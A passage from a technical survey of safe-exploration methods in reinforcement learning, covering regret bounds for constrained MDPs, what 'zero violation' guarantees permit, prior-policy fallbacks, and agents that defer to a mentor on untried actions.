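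H³ / (τ − c⁰) · √(S³ · A · K),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K. The average loss per episode therefore goes to zero. The learned model need not become accurate everywhere for this to happen. Liu and colleagues note that the estimated transition probabilities may never converge to the true ones, so the shield implied by the algorithm can stay wrong about actions that the agent has no reason to take.

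### Why a small slack slows learning

The slack appears in the denominator of the bound because the best policy may be off limits at first. Let s be the slack that remains under the baseline's raised cost. Let U be the amount by which the error margins raise the cost of the best safe policy, so its raised cost is at most τ + U. The agent can't follow this policy all the time, but it can follow it with probability

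γ = s / (s + U)

and the baseline otherwise. With s = 0.04 and U = 0.36, γ is 10%.

This mixture earns at most (1 − γ) · H less reward than the best policy. The optimistic argument requires the bonus on uncertain actions to make up for this loss, so that the mixture looks at least as good as the best policy really is. A bonus of x per unit of uncertainty adds x · γ · U = x · s · (1 − γ) to the mixture's reward, which covers the loss if x is at least H/s. Halving the slack s therefore doubles the required bonus, and with it the reward that the agent may lose by pursuing actions only because they are uncertain.

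A small slack also prolongs the initial phase in which the agent only repeats the baseline. For a slack below 1, the bound on the length of this phase grows with 1/(τ − c⁰)², so halving the slack can require up to four times as many episodes.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where a safe policy exists but nobody knows one. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, exceeds the cost limit in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a bound that doesn't depend on K. In this total, an episode below the limit can offset one above it.

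### DOPE and its experiments

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found its performance "singularly bad". It was so pessimistic about costs that it kept returning to the baseline. Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps the bonus on rewards and the surcharge on costs. Like UCRL2, it also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities the data allow.

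A favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe. DOPE prevents this by making the surcharge on costs large enough to cover the greatest possible difference between the policy's cost in the model and its real cost. As long as all the intervals are correct, a policy that stays within the limit in the model with the surcharge included also does so in the real environment. DOPE's regret bound depends on the slack in the same way as OptPess-LP's but is smaller by a factor of √S.

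The main experiments, from 2021, used two small simulated tasks:

| Task | States | Steps per episode | Cost | Limit on the expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three states in a circle | 3 | 6 | 1 for each step on which the agent stays put | 3 |
| Media streaming | 21 buffer levels | 10 | 1 for each use of the fast service | 5 |

In both tasks, the baseline was the best policy for a limit a fifth as high. The results are averages over 20 runs. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit in either task, while OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm without pessimism about costs, exceeded it substantially while learning. DOPE's regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes while the agent repeated the baseline, then flattened to the predicted square-root curve. On the streaming task, OptPess-LP hadn't explored enough by the end of the experiment for its regret to flatten.

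As a rough calculation for the three-state task, suppose the designer plans for a million episodes and accepts an error probability of 1%. OptPess-LP then gives an untried action a cost of about 97, although the maximum possible cost of an episode is 6. It has to repeat the baseline for at least 230,000 episodes before the baseline passes OptPess-LP's test. DOPE's margins shrink much faster when an action always has the same outcome, as every action does in this task. DOPE would need about 7,800 episodes if the baseline always took the same path.

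Bura and colleagues also varied the baseline. Less conservative baselines led to somewhat lower regret, although they leave less slack and so worsen the regret bound. A baseline that takes more risk usually earns more, so the agent loses less while following it. The differences were small, and they conclude that the exact choice of baseline is not crucial. The evidence for this is thin, since they tested only two tasks with at most 21 states and no baseline right at the limit.

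A later version, DOPE+, uses tighter margins. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced it, lowers the regret bound by a further factor of about √H. The paper also reports less regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes on a three-state task with 30 steps per episode.

### Finding a safer baseline first

If the baseline's risk is 4.9% and the limit is 5%, an action that might be fatal can be tried in about 0.1% of episodes, so the first trial takes about 950 episodes on average. A much safer policy may exist, so Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, looks for one before it tries to earn reward. The search ends when it finds a policy whose proven slack is at least half the largest slack any policy could have. During the search, MA-OPS uses the mixing formula to keep every episode within the limit.

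Suppose some policy in this example has no risk, so the largest possible slack is 5%. MA-OPS then ends up with a proven slack of at least 2.5%. This raises the rate for a possibly fatal action to 2.6% and cuts the average wait to 39 episodes.

Let d be the slack of the original baseline and ρ the largest slack of any policy. The search takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(dρ), and the regret over T episodes is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), leaving out the size of the MDP and logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that keeps every episode within the limit can improve on this dependence.

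Their proof of the second term uses two actions that both earn more than the baseline. One is well within the limit and the other exceeds it, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Until it finds out, it may take the two actions in only a small share of episodes, at most of order d/ρ. Their average costs differ by an amount of order ρ, so a single trial provides information of order ρ². The agent therefore gains information of order dρ per episode and needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the actions apart. No exploration strategy can avoid some delay after starting from a poor baseline.

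The proof covers tasks whose rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. For fixed rewards, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, describe it as an open question whether the leading term of the regret must depend on the slack. Their algorithm handles state spaces too large to list, if rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. It repeats the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's cost is too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with K.

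### What "no violation" means

All these algorithms guarantee zero constraint violation with high probability, but this guarantee allows accidents. A violation is an episode in which the agent uses a policy whose *expected* cost is above the limit, whatever actually happens in that episode. If an accident costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, an agent can have about 50 accidents in 1,000 episodes without a violation. If the untried action in the first calculation really is fatal, the agent has an accident the first time it takes it, and this doesn't count as a violation either.

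The limit also applies to each episode separately. An agent that uses the full 5% every time has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 episodes without an accident. This may be acceptable if somebody can repair the robot and start again, but the guarantee offers little protection if the damage is irreversible.

Neither of DOPE's two main tasks includes accidents. The costs measure how often the agent stays put or uses an expensive service, and it is natural to limit such things on average. The zero violations in these tests show that the algorithm keeps an average within bounds, in line with the theorem, but not how it would perform where a single event does the harm.

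*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a stricter rule, under which the average cost of each action the agent takes must stay within a limit at that step. A low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another. The method permits violations while the agent explores but bounds their total size. Kitamura and colleagues consider such rules too conservative for some purposes. A drone, for example, can use a lot of energy for a moment as long as its battery doesn't run out.

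A shield that must never allow an accident gains nothing from this. Its risk limit is zero, so it has no slack for untried actions, no matter how many safe episodes it completes under the baseline.

### Exploration backed by a prior policy

The algorithms described so far choose a complete policy before each episode. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), instead checks at each step whether the agent may go on exploring. It is designed for robots with continuous states and actions. It starts with a conservative policy, called the prior policy, which can come from a simulator or old data.

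At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses instead. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5, but not one with a cost of 7. An agent that incurs less cost early in the episode can therefore take actions with higher estimated costs later.

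Between episodes, the agent trains in a model learned from its data. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point on. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover wherever it can do better on its own.

The agent also gets a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain, even if their expected reward is low. Wendl and colleagues add it to keep the agent from getting stuck with the policies already proven safe. The bonus makes the agent collect data that could show other policies are safe while it learns the task. Several earlier methods collected such data in a separate phase, during which the agent could perform arbitrarily badly.

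With high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit, and its average regret goes to zero. The theorems assume that the prior policy is safe under every model compatible with the initial knowledge. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action, within known bounds, so data about one action reduce the uncertainty about similar ones. The smoothness assumption matters because SOOPER's test either allows an action or forbids it. If data about similar actions don't bring an untried action's pessimistic cost within the limit, the agent can't take that action even 4% of the time.

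In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from prior policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as those of the three rival methods that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit in two further simulated tests, one with camera images as input and one with a prior policy trained on two million recorded transitions.

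Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than DOPE's results on small tasks, because the delays and random disturbances were real. However, the safety theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the program estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, as the one in the MOReL experiments does.

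Like the other algorithms, SOOPER limits an expected cost and relies on resets between episodes. A shield's specification usually limits the probability of entering particular states instead. Wendl and colleagues leave limits of that kind to future work, along with learning in a single run without resets.

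## Asking a mentor to take the first step

If the agent has neither slack nor a reliable measure of similarity, it can still get its first sample by watching a mentor, someone who already knows the environment, take the action. A program known to be safe can also serve as the mentor.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that never gets a reset and need not live in an MDP. It starts with a countable list of world models, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and gives each a prior probability. After every step it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses an action as follows:

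1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1.
2. It values each policy by the expected future reward under the worst of these models.
3. It follows the policy with the highest worst-case value.

The parameter β sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to a model in which action b is good and 3% to one in which b is deadly. With β = 0.95, the first model alone has enough probability to meet the threshold, so the agent ignores the second and takes b. With β = 0.99, it must keep both models, so it treats b as deadly and takes the harmless action a.

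With a high β and no mentor, this agent would be locked in like a shield with a pessimistic default.

### When the agent hands over control

The agent therefore also keeps a list of models of how the mentor behaves, again with a probability for each. At each step, it draws one world model and one mentor model at random according to these probabilities and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. Let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy. The agent hands control to the mentor for one step if Y is zero or if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a new positive random number each time.

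In the running example, with rewards divided by ten, a earns 0.1 and b earns 0.98 on average. Suppose the agent assigns 30% probability to this world and 70% to one where b is always fatal. It also thinks the mentor is equally likely to always take a or always take b. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.1. X exceeds Y only if the agent draws both the good world and the mentor who takes b, which has probability 15%. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, it is small enough for the agent to ask in 44% of those cases. The agent therefore asks in 6.6% of episodes, and first asks after about 15 episodes.

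If the mentor takes b and nothing happens, the agent rules out the world where b is always fatal and takes b itself from then on. If the mentor has bad luck and falls, the good world's probability drops to 0.9%, but the agent still asks about once every 270 episodes. If the mentor takes a, the agent concludes that this mentor never takes b, so it has no reason to ask again. The agent then never takes b, although it still assigns a 30% probability to b being by far the better action.

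### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that the true environment is among the world models and the mentor's true policy is among the mentor models. They also assume that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, while the agent still treats a reward of zero as possible. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero.

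The agent can do better than the mentor by choosing among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action that earns 1 and another that earns ½. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, whatever β is.

These results give no rate of convergence. Like the guarantees for R-max, they also ignore any trap the agent has already entered.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history and the action just chosen, within limits on time and memory that depend on the list of world models. The probability that the agent ever causes the first occurrence of E by its own choice is at most

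(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The constant c_E is the twin's prior probability divided by w(μ). The two environments are indistinguishable until E happens, so this ratio doesn't change before then. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin in its set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

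Nobody has to list the bad events in advance, but β may have to be extremely close to 1. If c_E is 1% and w(μ) is 0.1%, keeping the probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for an initial period, which can raise the probability of the true environment. If that probability rose to 50%, 1 − β could be as large as one in 20,000.

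"The agent takes b" is an event of this kind, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the first trial of b to the mentor. Once the mentor has tried it, b has a precedent and the theorem no longer applies to it, even if the mentor avoided harm only by luck. The theorem also doesn't rule out a chance accident after a familiar action, because E has to be recognisable when the agent chooses.

### Requiring more than one precedent

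Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the agent and strengthen the bound in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It maximises ordinary expected reward, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to a new action leading to −L for ever, the action's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring the value down to −1.

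The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E by its own choice only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E) − C),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors have to cause the first 36 occurrences. L therefore also determines how many samples of b the mentors must supply before the agent may take b itself.

The agent can have several mentors, who also take over at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps.

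### A loss measure for irreparable harm

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the risk of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, without Bayesian beliefs. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The loss is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

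This measure is much stricter than average regret. An agent with a 0.1% risk at every step loses only 0.001 per step on average, but has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues require the total loss to go to zero as the run gets longer. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The two-door example showed that no agent can solve this problem without help. Plaut and colleagues prove that even a mentor is not enough in general. If the share of steps on which an algorithm asks the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case loss approaches 1, the highest possible.

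To see why, suppose the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. Divide the range of possible situations into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

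### When the rate of asking falls to zero

The mentor in this example follows a rule too complicated to learn from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains policies that give every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than c metres", the dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes at 50 metres but not at 20. The situations must also vary randomly enough that they don't concentrate on a few points. If an adversary may choose them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the braking rules fail.

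The last assumption is similarity. Using the mentor's answer from one situation in another lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them, where L is now a constant that the agent needn't know. The agent then works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm called Hedge proposes an action, giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. (The agent also asks at random times to train Hedge.)
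2. The agent looks in its memory for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.

Hedge limits how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each error can be. Together they bring the total loss and the rate of asking to zero as the run gets longer.

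The upper bound on how often the agent asks for help falls slowly when situations have many features. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* improves the bound on the number of queries to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of features. Halving the bound on the rate of asking takes a run 16 times as long with one feature and about four million times as long with ten.

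In the same paper's result for MDPs, described earlier, the mentor and the agent start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it loses there counts against it, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's comparison.

### Actions that the mentor never takes

Until the memory contains an example of b, b fails the similarity test everywhere, so the agent asks the mentor whenever Hedge proposes it. If the mentor takes b once, the memory contains an example, and the agent can use b in similar situations. The agent still treats untried actions as unsafe, but it asks the mentor where a shield would block the action. The proof of lock-in no longer applies, because the data now also include actions the mentor chooses.

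If the mentor never takes b, the agent never does either. This violates none of the guarantees, since they all compare the agent with the mentor. Compared with a mentor who always takes a, the agent has no loss, but it still forgoes 8.8 units of reward per episode. Cohen and Hutter prove a similar limit for their agent. The probability that it never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1 as β approaches 1, provided a program can recognise such actions within the same limits on time and memory.

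A lower β can make such an action permissible if other evidence makes the dangerous worlds improbable enough. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. Similarity between actions can also make such an action permissible, as in the tightrope example.

A third way is to have a mentor who occasionally takes b. *Safe Learning* describes a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for environments with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about them. In this setting, the agent approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

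However, b isn't safe enough for a good mentor under Plaut and colleagues' loss measure. A mentor who takes b in every episode has only a 1% chance of avoiding the pit for 228 episodes. The mentor's product goes to zero as the episodes continue, so matching it doesn't guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Their guarantee therefore suits specifications that permit almost no risk, whereas b is acceptable under one that permits a 5% risk.

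### What the mentor costs

A mentor may still have a great deal of work to do even if the rate of asking goes to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem leaves the mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, about 26% around the billionth, and about 4% around the trillionth. A designer could choose a different schedule, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

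*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can abstain from acting but has no mentor, since capable mentors can be expensive or impractical at scale. The agent explores only in fairly familiar situations, where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, although the bound gets much worse as the number of features grows. Plaut also proves that no algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from anything familiar. Abstaining can therefore replace a mentor only where the agent can learn in small steps from familiar situations.

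### Mentors who make mistakes

All these safety guarantees depend on the mentor's conduct. Cohen and Hutter point out that their mentor has less to do than a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in. A supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, while a mentor only has to avoid performing it, and is unlikely to perform a complicated one. But a mentor who does cause a disaster sets a precedent for it. Ebtekar and Cohen add that a mentor may take over in a situation that someone else's actions created. They say that we need to study whether mentors can remain safe in such situations.

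Two papers from October 2026 show that an agent can learn from a mentor who is often wrong, but under conditions that aren't guaranteed to hold where a shield is used. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a learner pays for an expert's answers and learns to correct them. Its average regret goes to zero, but the theorem covers one-round decisions with bounded losses, so no error is irreparable.

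*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an expert that plans a route across a simulated frozen lake without allowing for slips. The expert never reaches the goal. A learner that follows the expert's route but may deviate from it reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes, compared with at most 28% for three other methods. A fall into a hole only ends the episode, so the learner can risk falling to find out where the expert is wrong.

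### Whether anyone can compute it

Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only with a very simple list of world models. The approximate algorithm in their appendix goes through every possible history up to its planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two rewards and one observation, the number of histories has 277 digits. But they argue that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning would help their agent too, and that practical approximations may preserve its properties. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can't be computed exactly. They hope neural networks can approximate it, but report no experiments.

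Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference for this reason, and their agent needs only a way to measure how familiar a situation is. But Hedge has to keep a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class. For a VC dimension of 3, one feature and a million steps, the bound on the size of this approximation is about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues leave a faster algorithm as an open question. In *Safe Learning*, any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well enough can replace Hedge, so a designer could use a faster one if the mentor's class allows it.
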